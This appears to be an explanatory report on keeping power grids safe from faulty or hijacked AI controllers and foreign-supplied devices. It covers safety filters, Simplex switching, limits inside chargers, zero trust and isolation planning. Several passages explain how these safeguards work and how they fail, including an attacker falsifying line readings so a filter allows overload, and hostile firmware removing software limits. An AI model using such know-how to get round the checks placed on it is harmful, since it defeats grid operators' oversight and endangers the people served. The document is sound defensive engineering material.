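A rule's exemptions make it easier to judge whether the rule is protectionist. The EU's inverter condition still lets Indian and American manufacturers compete for funded projects, so it does not simply reserve the market for European companies, although they will benefit. The American restriction by default requires approval for every foreign-made model, including those from allies, which makes a commercial motive more plausible. The restriction could also be meant to improve security, because a domestic factory is easier to inspect.

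A state with no domestic manufacturer must choose among foreign suppliers. Excluding the cheapest one may mean fewer solar panels for the same money, and may only replace dependence on China with dependence on the United States. The state can share the cost of testing with its neighbours and buy from countries that are unlikely to act together. It can also cut remote access to large plants, as Lithuania has done, which requires trained staff but no domestic factory.

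## Limits that keep AI and devices within safe bounds

A grid company can assume that any AI controller or device may malfunction or be used in an attack, and limit the harm each one can do. This approach is useful because the company cannot prove that every AI controller will behave well, and often cannot replace the foreign inverters it already has. Some limits restrict the AI's commands before they reach the equipment, while others are built into the devices or the wiring.

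### Correcting a command before it takes effect

Runtime assurance places a simple, checked safeguard between a complex controller and the equipment. It works in four steps:

1. The AI proposes a command, u_AI.
2. A filter checks u_AI against a list of limits. If the command satisfies them all, the filter passes it on unchanged.
3. If not, the filter finds the nearest command u that does. In mathematical terms, it minimises |u − u_AI|² subject to the limits.
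4. If no command satisfies all the limits, a simple backup controller takes over.

Suppose the price of power drops and the AI commands a 900 MW increase in car charging within one minute, but the operator allows an increase of only 300 MW per minute. The filter instead sends the nearest permitted command, which is 300 MW. If the AI keeps sending its original command and the grid still has spare capacity, charging reaches the full 900 MW increase after three minutes.

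Then a power line fails, and charging has to fall by 400 MW within a minute to keep a neighbouring line from overheating. If the 300 MW limit also applies to reductions, no command can meet both requirements. The backup controller follows a priority order that engineers set in advance. It protects the line first, so it cuts 400 MW and ignores prices and drivers' targets.

The filter keeps the grid safe, but good service still depends on the AI, because the permitted command nearest to its request is not always the most useful one. If the AI requests 600 MW in the north and 300 MW in the south, and the limit for both together is 300 MW, the filter allows 300 MW in the north and nothing in the south. Drivers in the south then have to wait, however urgently they need a charge.

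The main advantage of a filter is that the operator has less to check and can concentrate on the limits, the filter and the backup controller, leaving the AI unexamined. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) points out that grid operators may be unable to verify every new controller and that manufacturers may not want to share their algorithms.

### Slowing down before the limit

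A load can be below its limit and still be rising too fast to stop in time. Control barrier functions deal with this by turning a limit on the state of the equipment into a limit on each command. Let h be the distance to the limit. Line B in the earlier substation example overheats above 60 MW and carries 50 MW, so h is 10 MW. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −a × h,

where a is a positive constant that engineers choose. If a is 0.5 per minute, the load may rise by 5 MW per minute when h is 10 MW, by 1 MW per minute when h is 2 MW, and not at all when h is zero. As long as the condition holds, h can shrink but never becomes negative.

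This guarantee requires an accurate model of the equipment and accurate measurements. If an attacker makes line B appear to carry 20 MW less than it does, the filter still calculates 20 MW of room when the line reaches its real limit, and it lets the load rise by 10 MW per minute. Giving the filter its own sensor makes this attack harder.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture switches controllers instead of correcting their commands. It has an advanced controller that performs well but cannot be proved safe, a baseline controller that has been proved safe, and a decision module that chooses between them.

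*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applied this to a solar inverter in a simulated microgrid, a small local grid that can run on its own. The advanced controller was a neural network. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the decision module predicted the effect of the network's next command and switched to the baseline controller if that command might lead to a state from which the baseline could not recover. It switched back once there was enough margin again.

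With only the solar inverter connected, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in about 68 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 for the baseline controller. Damare and colleagues tested the switch with a faulty controller that kept raising the voltage. The module took control about three time steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have passed its safety limit.

This small margin was enough partly because the module's model of the microgrid was very accurate, with voltages that differed from the simulator's by about 0.2% at most. The decision module and the baseline controller also ran inside the simulator, which avoided the one-step delay in commands from the neural network, which ran on a separate computer. A safeguard with that delay would have used up a third of the margin.

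### What recent tests found

In the most demanding recent test, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) asked a professional driver to try to drive a full-size car out of a marked corridor (*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*). At each step, their filter compared 129 possible commands and chose the safe one nearest to the driver's. If it found no safe command, it used a recovery controller.

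The car stayed in the corridor in every session, at speeds of up to 75 km/h. The filter changed 84.1% of the driver's commands. Near the limit of the situations it classified as recoverable, it changed 99% of commands and often steered the opposite way from the driver. In the safest tenth of situations, it changed only 15%.

Simulations by Sahin and colleagues show how much the filter depends on its model, in this case the tyre grip it assumes. At each grip level tested, the car stayed in the corridor in all 30 trials when the filter had the correct value.

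| True grip | Grip the filter assumed | Trials in which the car left the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |

Overestimating grip was much worse on a slippery surface. But a pessimistic model is not necessarily safe, because underestimating grip also caused failures. A correction that suits a slippery road can push a car with good grip off course.

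The filter was also a learned approximation, which Sahin and colleagues treat as uncertified. It tracked only the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel could have crossed the line without counting as a failure.

Two other driving experiments had similar results. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an undertrained driving program hit the road boundaries 72 times across four scenarios without the filter and never with it. The filter in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) let a driver accelerate on straights but cut the requested torque by over 1,200 newton-metres as the car entered turns.

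The recent evidence for power grids comes from simulations. In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) put a filter inside each of several inverters on a 39-node test grid. Each inverter measured the frequency at its own connection and adjusted its power when the frequency approached a limit of 0.07 Hz above or below normal. After a sudden 525 MW rise in demand, the filters kept the frequency within the limit at several inverters where it had exceeded the limit without them. The filters need no data link, so an attacker cannot mislead them by altering messages.

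The filters failed in two situations. When two of the inverters could not supply more power, the frequency at one of them fell below the limit. Filters that reacted too slowly also let the frequency pass the limit, although the simulations showed no violations up to a time constant of about 12 milliseconds.

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a safety filter on a learned controller. After forced line outages on a small grid, the controller kept the grid running for an average of 50 of 200 steps without the filter and 158 with it. When Malik also split the decisions between two levels, the grid ran for all 200 steps.

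Even with the filter, the most heavily loaded line reached an average of 114% of its limit in the single-level version, probably because the filter replaced a rejected action with no action, which does not relieve an already overloaded line. On a larger grid, every version lasted all 200 steps, with or without the filter. The preprint also contains leftover drafting notes and describes the filter inconsistently, so its figures are weak evidence.

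### Limits inside the devices

Limits inside each charger apply no matter who sends the command, so they still work if an attacker controls the aggregator's cloud, where a filter would be no help.

The simplest limit is a random start delay. If each of 400,000 chargers waits a random time of up to ten minutes, their combined load of 2.8 GW builds up at about 4.7 MW per second (2,800 MW / 600 s) instead of arriving all at once. Regulations in Great Britain have required new home chargers to have such a delay since 2022, although the owner can cancel it.

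Long delays make it harder to use the same cars to balance the grid. Devices in NESO's home-charger trial responded within two minutes on average, which would be impossible with a ten-minute delay. A charger could skip the delay when it measures the grid frequency itself and finds that the change would help, for example if it is told to stop charging while the frequency is low. An attacker then could not use the fast response to push a low frequency lower.

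A ramp limit makes each charger change its power gradually. If a charger takes five minutes to go from zero to full power, the fleet's demand grows by 9.3 MW per second even when all the chargers start together. Unlike a start delay, a ramp limit also covers changes during a charging session. It can't apply to electrical faults, when a charger must stop at once, so a false fault signal could still cause a sudden drop in demand.

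Chargers also need a safe default for when they lose contact with the aggregator. If the aggregator's cloud fails at 7 p.m. while all 400,000 cars are waiting for cheap power, a default of "start charging" adds 2.8 GW. If it fails at 2 a.m. while they are all charging, a default of "stop" removes 2.8 GW. A safer default is for each charger to keep following its stored schedule, then switch to a low charging rate at a random time. At 2 kW per car, the fleet would draw 0.8 GW.

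A hardware interlock physically prevents a dangerous action. For example, a circuit breaker limits how much power a charger can draw, whatever its software does.

#### If the supplier can rewrite the firmware

| Limit | What it restricts | Does it survive hostile firmware? |
|---|---|---|
| Random delay or ramp limit in the charger's software | How fast the fleet's demand changes | No |
| Default on lost contact | What a device does without instructions | No |
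| Safety filter in an inverter's software | Commands that would break a limit | No |
| Delay on a separate chip that accepts no remote updates | How fast the fleet's demand changes | Yes |
| Circuit breaker or other hardware interlock | The power of one device or site | Yes, but devices can still switch together |
| Cap on the capacity one company controls | The total that company can switch | Yes, if the records of who controls what are correct |

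The software limits protect against an outsider who can only send commands, and against mistakes in a schedule. A supplier, or a thief with its signing key, could remove them all with one update and then switch the whole fleet at once.

A separate chip avoids this if the charger's main processor cannot bypass it. It also makes inspection more useful, because no later update can change what the laboratory examined. But nobody can fix a flaw in the chip remotely, so it should do very little, perhaps only delay each start.

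### Caps on what one company can switch

A cap on suppliers and aggregators would ensure that no company can switch more power than the grid's reserves can cover. In continental Europe the cap would have to be 3 GW or less, or half that for batteries and vehicle-to-grid cars, which can swing by twice their rating.

A cap on sales would be impractical. If six suppliers account for 219 GW of inverters in Europe, as Groothuis claims, Europe would need at least 73 suppliers to keep each one within 3 GW. A regulator could instead cap the capacity each company can control remotely. A supplier that had sold 50 GW could comply by giving up remote access to most of it, so the cap would give companies a reason to adopt local control like Lithuania's.

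A charger's capacity should count towards the totals of both its manufacturer and its aggregator, since either company can switch it on or off. Companies that depend on the same cloud service or firmware should count as one. Culler, Stolworthy and colleagues warn in *Securing the Modern Grid* (2025) that battery manufacturers also supply parts for solar and wind plants on shared platforms, so one compromise can affect several kinds of equipment. The cap would have to apply across the whole connected grid, since a company with 1 GW in each of ten European countries controls 10 GW.

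### Removing the dangerous consequence by physical design

The US government's Idaho National Laboratory promotes a method called cyber-informed engineering. Engineers start with the worst physical consequence, assume an attacker already controls the software, and look for a change in the equipment that makes that consequence impossible or much less harmful.

A hypothetical bus depot has 100 chargers of 100 kW each and a transformer that can supply 4 MW. Software normally shares the power between the buses. If an attacker turned on every charger at full power, the load would reach 10 MW and could destroy the transformer, which might take months to replace.

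A protective relay could disconnect the depot before the transformer overheated, but then no bus would charge. Another solution is to divide the chargers into five groups of 2 MW, each with a breaker that closes only when someone inserts a key. With only two keys, the load cannot exceed 4 MW, whatever the software does. However, staff have to move the keys during the night and cannot charge all the buses slowly at the same time.

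This approach suits a country that cannot choose its suppliers freely, because it does not rely on trusting the software. Culler and colleagues estimate that Chinese manufacturers produce 70 to 90% of essential grid components, including inverters, batteries and control systems. They acknowledge that cyber-informed engineering and the laboratory's other tools cannot remove all the risks of depending on foreign suppliers. Physical limits are easier to build into a depot or substation than into a fleet of home chargers, where the danger comes from many individually harmless loads switching at once.

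### The allied guidance on AI in operational technology

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published in December with Australian agencies and other partners, sets out four principles. Operators should understand the risks of AI and train their staff; use AI only where it suits the task better than an established method; make clear who is responsible for it and test it thoroughly; and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

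Several of the agencies' recommendations resemble runtime assurance. The agencies advise operators to define safe limits for their equipment and return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI's performance falls below a set threshold. They also advise operators to try the AI on separate test equipment first, and later to log its decisions under its own identity. Buyers should ask suppliers where a product uses AI, whether they can turn the AI off, and whether the product works without a constant internet connection.

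#### Whether a person can act in time

The agencies want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. But they warn that "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". They propose adding points at which a person can intervene, for example when the equipment reaches a safety threshold, but do not specify how much time that person needs. Earlier examples in this field allow widely different amounts of time.

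| Situation | Time available | What a person can usefully do |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 chargers start at once on the small 60 Hz example grid | About 1 second until load shedding | Set limits in advance |
| Iberian blackout, from the transformer trip near Granada until the grid fell out of step with Europe | 22 seconds | Very little once it has begun |
| Balancing instruction to a charging fleet | About 2 minutes | Approve the total, but not each car's schedule |
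| Opening lines to relieve congestion | Less than 30 minutes in Belgium, about 45 in Germany | Check and approve each proposal |

Requiring approval for every command would therefore make the fastest controls useless or turn approval into a formality. People can contribute more by setting the limits that a filter enforces and deciding when the AI may operate. Thapa and colleagues describe a similar approach, "bounded deployment", which restricts an AI system's permissions and connections, keeps a way to undo its actions, and requires human approval for selected steps.

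Limits inside devices can also give people time to act. Suppose an operator needs one minute to notice that a fleet of cars has unexpectedly begun charging and to cancel the order. If each charger waits a random time of up to ten minutes before starting, about 280 MW of demand has started by then. Without the delay, the full 2.8 GW would start in the first second. Chargers that are still waiting can obey the cancellation immediately, because cancelling a charge that hasn't started doesn't change demand.

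The guidance is voluntary, and it is less detailed about AI that controls equipment directly. Both of its worked examples concern predictive maintenance, in which software recommends repairs and people have days to consider them. CISA and its partners note that current international standards for AI are written mainly for office IT, so a grid company has no established standard for certifying an AI controller.

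## Running essential services when networks and suppliers cannot be trusted

Limits on commands and devices reduce the harm a bad instruction can do, but they don't help a control room that has lost its network or its supplier. Governments now advise utilities to plan for this by working out how to keep the electricity on without outside help while an intruder is inside their systems.

### Why a firewall is no longer enough

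Utilities traditionally protected their control networks with a perimeter of firewalls, and the equipment inside carried out any command that reached it. Remote maintenance weakened this protection because suppliers needed access through the firewall. Cloud control moved some decisions outside the perimeter. Home chargers and solar inverters were never inside it because utilities cannot extend their firewalls to customers' homes.

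An intruder who gets past the perimeter faces few further checks. At the small Polish heat and power plant, for example, any device on the private mobile network could contact any other.

Zero trust is a security model in which being inside the network does not by itself grant access. The system checks who is making each request, from which device and for what purpose. Suppose a manufacturer's technician needs to change one setting on one bus charger. If the network is protected only at its perimeter, a single login might give access to the whole control network. Under zero trust, the system confirms the technician's identity, checks that a repair is booked and grants access to only that charger for two hours. A thief with the technician's password would still need a second proof of identity and a booked repair.

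### Zero trust for equipment that cannot check a password

Much grid equipment is too old to make such checks. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), which CISA wrote with the US energy and defence departments and others, describes how to adapt the model. The agencies consider it neither reasonable nor feasible to apply office security methods to operational technology unchanged.

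| Usual practice in an office | Problem in OT | What the agencies advise |
|---|---|---|
| Every device checks who is contacting it | Old controllers cannot | Put a guarded computer, called a jump host, in front of them to do the checking |
| Encrypt all traffic | Delay can disrupt control | Sign commands first; encrypt data that enters or leaves the control network |
| Install security updates quickly | Equipment cannot restart at will | Wait for planned maintenance; meanwhile isolate and watch the device |
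| Scan the network to list its devices | A scan can knock an old device offline | Listen passively to existing traffic |
| Refuse access in case of doubt | Staff may need to act at once in an emergency | Keep closely monitored emergency accounts |

Verifying who sent an order to open a breaker matters more than keeping the order secret. CISA adds that an expired certificate will not halt operations if messages are signed but not encrypted. This is true only if the device responds to the expired certificate by raising an alarm and continuing to operate, unlike the chargers in the earlier example of the overheating transformer.

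OT traffic changes little from day to day, which helps defenders because software can learn the normal pattern and flag departures from it. However, the learning period has to include every way the plant operates. A detector trained without data from a restart after a blackout might raise hundreds of alarms during one. Engineers can instead specify which commands are valid in each state of the equipment, which takes more work but covers rare situations.

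An intruder who controls the jump host can reach everything behind it, so the agencies recommend protecting it with two-factor login, frequent updates and constant monitoring. Their guide does not measure how many attacks the approach would prevent.

### CI Fortify: planning for an intruder and no outside help

Zero trust limits how far an intruder can move, but a utility still needs a plan for an intruder it cannot remove. The Australian Signals Directorate published the first such plan, *CI Fortify* (2025), which set operators of essential services the goal of disconnecting their vital systems from all other networks for three months without interrupting service.

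CISA launched an American initiative under the same name on 5 May 2026. In a commentary for the trade magazine POWER, JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense explains that the initiative's main assumption is that, in a conflict, attackers will already have some access to a utility's control network and the utility cannot rely on anyone outside to restore the network. Operators should be able to work safely in isolation for "weeks to months".

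Isolation here means cutting data links, though power can still flow to and from neighbouring grids. To prepare for it, an operator identifies its critical customers, sets a target for what it must deliver to them, and works out which systems it needs to meet that target, according to TechTarget's *CISA launches critical infrastructure cyber resilience initiative*. A city utility might decide that its hospitals, waterworks and telephone exchanges need 120 MW at all times, even if other customers lose power.

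In July 2026 the Australian agency and its partners added a technical guide to isolation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) includes a plan for an invented transmission company, which disconnects in stages as the threat grows:

1. Staff working from home lose access to the control systems.
2. Staff in the office lose remote access too.
3. The company cuts every link between its control systems and its other networks.
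4. It cuts the less important links to other companies' control systems.
5. It isolates its vital systems completely.

The company gives up convenience first and coordination with its neighbours last, and it has to define in advance what triggers each stage. CISA advises operators to follow official guidance on when to isolate, but that guidance may not arrive if telephone and internet connections have already failed.

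Complete isolation works only if the vital systems share nothing with the office network. The Australian Signals Directorate lists shared switches, servers, backups, login services and clocks among the hidden connections. It advises operators to treat any link rented from a telecoms company as potentially hostile and to encrypt the traffic with a separate device. It accepts virtual separation on shared equipment only as a temporary measure. This is also a reason not to rely on a 5G slice that shares servers with public traffic.

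#### What happens if isolation fails

Disconnecting a system does not remove an intruder, and destructive software already inside can run without further commands. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore pairs isolation with the ability to rebuild vital systems from scratch, using tested offline backups.

A backup is useful only if it predates the intrusion. If an intruder entered in March and attacked in December, copies from the summer may contain the intruder's changes. Comparing a backup with the running software would not reveal those changes, because both would contain them. Printed control logic and specifications, which CISA also advises operators to keep, provide an independent check.

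In September 2026, CISA and its partners were still assessing how well operators can isolate their systems and recover. They plan to use the findings to write recovery guidance, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. Matthew Rogers, a control-systems expert at CISA, warned that small, separate tests can succeed while the whole system still fails. MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises* reports that a programme of discussion exercises was about to start in October. These exercises will help staff find gaps in a plan, but staff must disconnect the real systems to show that it works.

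### A utility that controls charging through the cloud

Suppose a city utility has 20,000 home chargers in its area. An aggregator schedules them from the cloud, using limits that the utility sends for each transformer. When the utility disconnects, it loses the schedule and can no longer send those limits.

| Function | What stops | What must run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Charging schedules | The aggregator no longer receives new transformer limits | A safe default in each charger |
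| Fleet readings | The control room loses the fleet's total | Load measurements at substations |
| Forecasts | Satellite images and weather data stop arriving | A simple forecast from past demand and local sensors |
| Staff logins | Accounts that a cloud or office server checks stop working | A separate login server |
| Clocks and certificates | Clocks drift apart and certificates expire | A local time source and certificate service |
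| Public fast chargers | The operator cannot approve payments | A stored list of customers, or free charging |

The chargers stay connected to the aggregator through their owners' broadband. If the internet still works, the aggregator's software keeps scheduling cars according to old transformer limits. If an attacker controls that software, the utility cannot stop the attack by isolating itself. It can only rely on limits inside the chargers or disconnect whole streets.

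If the internet fails, the chargers' default setting determines whether the local network can supply them. The 20,000 chargers draw 140 MW at 7 kW each, which is too much for a network with 60 MW to spare. At 2 kW each they draw only 40 MW, which the network can supply. Ten hours at 2 kW adds 20 kWh to a car, enough for about 100 km, so most drivers could manage for weeks. They would lose cheap charging, and the grid operator could no longer use the chargers as a flexible reserve.

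Recovery can also fail because a replacement system depends on the supplier's online services. If an intruder wipes the server that controls charging at a bus depot, engineers may have a replacement and a clean backup but be unable to start the program until it contacts the supplier's licence server. They may also need the internet to receive a login code for the supplier's support site and to download firmware from its cloud. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* lists licence servers and business network connections among the dependencies operators should find in advance. An offline licence, a local emergency account and a stored copy of the firmware would solve the depot's problem, but the operator has to negotiate them before the crisis.

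Manual operation is the last resort and requires many people. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five employees, so a utility operating 40 substations manually would need about 200. In an outage lasting months, most utilities will need automation that runs locally, with manual work only at the most important sites.

### Running an island and restarting a dead grid

If the surrounding grid has also lost power, a utility needs its own supply. A microgrid can open the breaker that connects it to the main grid and keep running on its own as an electrical island. At least one generator or battery inverter must then set the voltage and frequency for the others. Ordinary solar inverters follow an existing signal and switch off without one, so a street full of solar panels usually loses power too.

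A small change in load can disturb a small island. On an island with 10 MW of generators and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, 100 chargers switching on together add 0.7 MW of load and make the frequency fall at 50 × 0.7 / (2 × 4 × 10), or about 0.44 Hz per second. That is nearly as fast as the fall that 400,000 chargers cause on the 30 GW example grid.

An emergency and a planned trial, neither involving an attacker, show that islands can work on a small scale. In September 2013, storms cut the only transmission line to Borrego Springs, a desert town in California. During the repairs, the local microgrid used diesel generators and batteries to supply more than 1,000 of about 2,800 customers, but most were left without power. In 2019, the German town of Bordesholm, with about 8,000 residents, deliberately disconnected from the European grid for around an hour and supplied everyone from a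 large battery and local renewable power.

A black start joins such islands into a working grid. Engineers energise a line from the first power station to the next and reconnect customers in small blocks so that generation can keep up. They match the frequency and timing of two islands before closing the breaker between them. In live trials in Scotland, the Distributed ReStart project showed that a biomass plant near Lockerbie could energise part of a dead local network, which operators usually use large power stations to do.

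Customers' equipment can disrupt a grid restart. When power returns after hours without electricity, refrigerators and heaters all run at once, and electric cars resume charging. If 500 cars on a newly connected block start charging together, they add 3.5 MW of unplanned load. The random start delay that protects a large grid is therefore even more valuable during a restart.

An attacker also makes a restart harder because engineers can no longer trust the readings they use to rebuild the grid. The US defence research agency DARPA tested a restart under these conditions in November 2018 on Plum Island, New York, where utility crews tried to restart a small test grid while a team playing the attackers interfered. Public accounts mostly describe the exercise, so they are weak evidence of how long a real restart under attack would take. The Iberian restart suggests that it would be slow, because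 several sections of the grid that had been restarted separately failed even without an attacker.

### Regaining control of equipment that others built

A utility may depend on the same foreign company for maintenance, software and spare parts. It can take back some control without replacing the equipment.

#### Access that the buyer opens and closes

With brokered access, the supplier can reach a device only through a gateway that the utility controls. The supplier first names the device and the job. A utility employee approves the request and opens a connection to that device for a fixed time. The gateway checks the supplier's identity, records the session and closes it when the time is up. CISA notes that operators often use such time limits to restrict suppliers' connections to maintenance periods.

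The arrangement suits substations and bus depots. It doesn't work for home chargers, which connect to the manufacturer's cloud without passing through the utility.

#### Code and keys in escrow

In an escrow agreement, a neutral agent keeps the supplier's source code and hands it to the buyer if the supplier goes bankrupt or ends support. The code is useless without the tools and instructions for turning it into working firmware. The buyer should therefore have someone build the firmware from the deposited code and check that it matches what the devices run.

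Most devices would still reject that firmware without the manufacturer's signature. The agent could also hold the signing key, but anyone who stole it could sign firmware for every customer's devices. It would be safer to buy devices that accept a second key, which belongs to the buyer and works only on the buyer's equipment.

The contract must also state whether a government order to stop support releases the deposit. If the escrow agent is in the same country as the supplier, the order may bind both. Escrow is less practical for a large AI model in a foreign cloud, since its owner is unlikely to deposit it and a small utility could hardly run it. A smaller model on the utility's own computers would be a more realistic replacement.

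#### Software inventories and spare equipment

A software bill of materials lists the components inside a product. When someone publishes a flaw in a common component, the utility can look up which of its devices contain that component, even while disconnected. According to CISA, suppliers provide these lists for some newer control systems but rarely for old ones. When no list is available, CISA suggests examining how well the supplier finds and fixes flaws.

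Utilities usually stock spares for ordinary breakdowns. If two of 100 controllers fail each year, four spares seem like plenty, but an attack that ruins all 100 leaves 96 sites without a replacement. A spare for every site may be too expensive. If 15 substations can supply the critical customers, 15 spares with clean firmware, stored near those sites, would restore the most important service. Each spare would have the same flaw as the controller it replaces, so engineers have to block the route the attacker used before connecting the spare.

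### What isolation costs

Local servers, spares and drills cost money every year and may never be needed. A regulated utility generally needs its regulator's approval to recover these costs from customers, and a small utility has few customers to spread them across. A $1 million programme costs $2 per customer for a utility with 500,000 customers and $200 for one with 5,000. Larger utilities need more equipment, but their design, testing and training costs don't grow in proportion to their size.

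Federal help may not close this gap. MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports that CISA's strategy of October 2026 concentrates resources on systems whose failure would do the most damage, so a town's water or power company is unlikely to be a high priority. CISA also plans to strengthen its ten regional offices, which may advise such companies. Neighbouring utilities could share spares, though a single attack might leave them all needing the same part.

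Isolation also delays security updates. An unpatched flaw matters less while no outsider can reach the device, but staff have to bring files in on USB sticks, which can carry malicious software. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that the computers that scan these sticks may be missing updates too. Reconnecting with months of unpatched flaws increases the danger again, so the utility should install the updates first.

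Disconnecting too readily is risky. When a grid company isolates itself, neighbouring companies lose measurements they use for state estimation, and the system operator loses a way to send it instructions. If ten companies isolate themselves in response to the same warning, they could make the grid harder to balance, even if the warning is false. Voice links that don't depend on public telecoms would reduce this problem, but a person reading out figures every few minutes cannot replace readings that arrive every second.

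Isolation from outside networks disrupts AI tools the most, because many need outside data or run in someone else's cloud. A data diode, which physically allows data to travel in only one direction, can keep sending measurements to an outside model but cannot bring the model's forecast back. A second diode could carry forecasts in, but false forecasts could arrive by the same route.

If a control room loses its solar forecast, its operators can hold more reserve, at a higher cost. Losing an AI tool that chooses switching actions is harder to handle, because the operators must then choose those actions themselves. The utility can test whether they can do so by switching the tool off for a few planned shifts each year, while help is still available.
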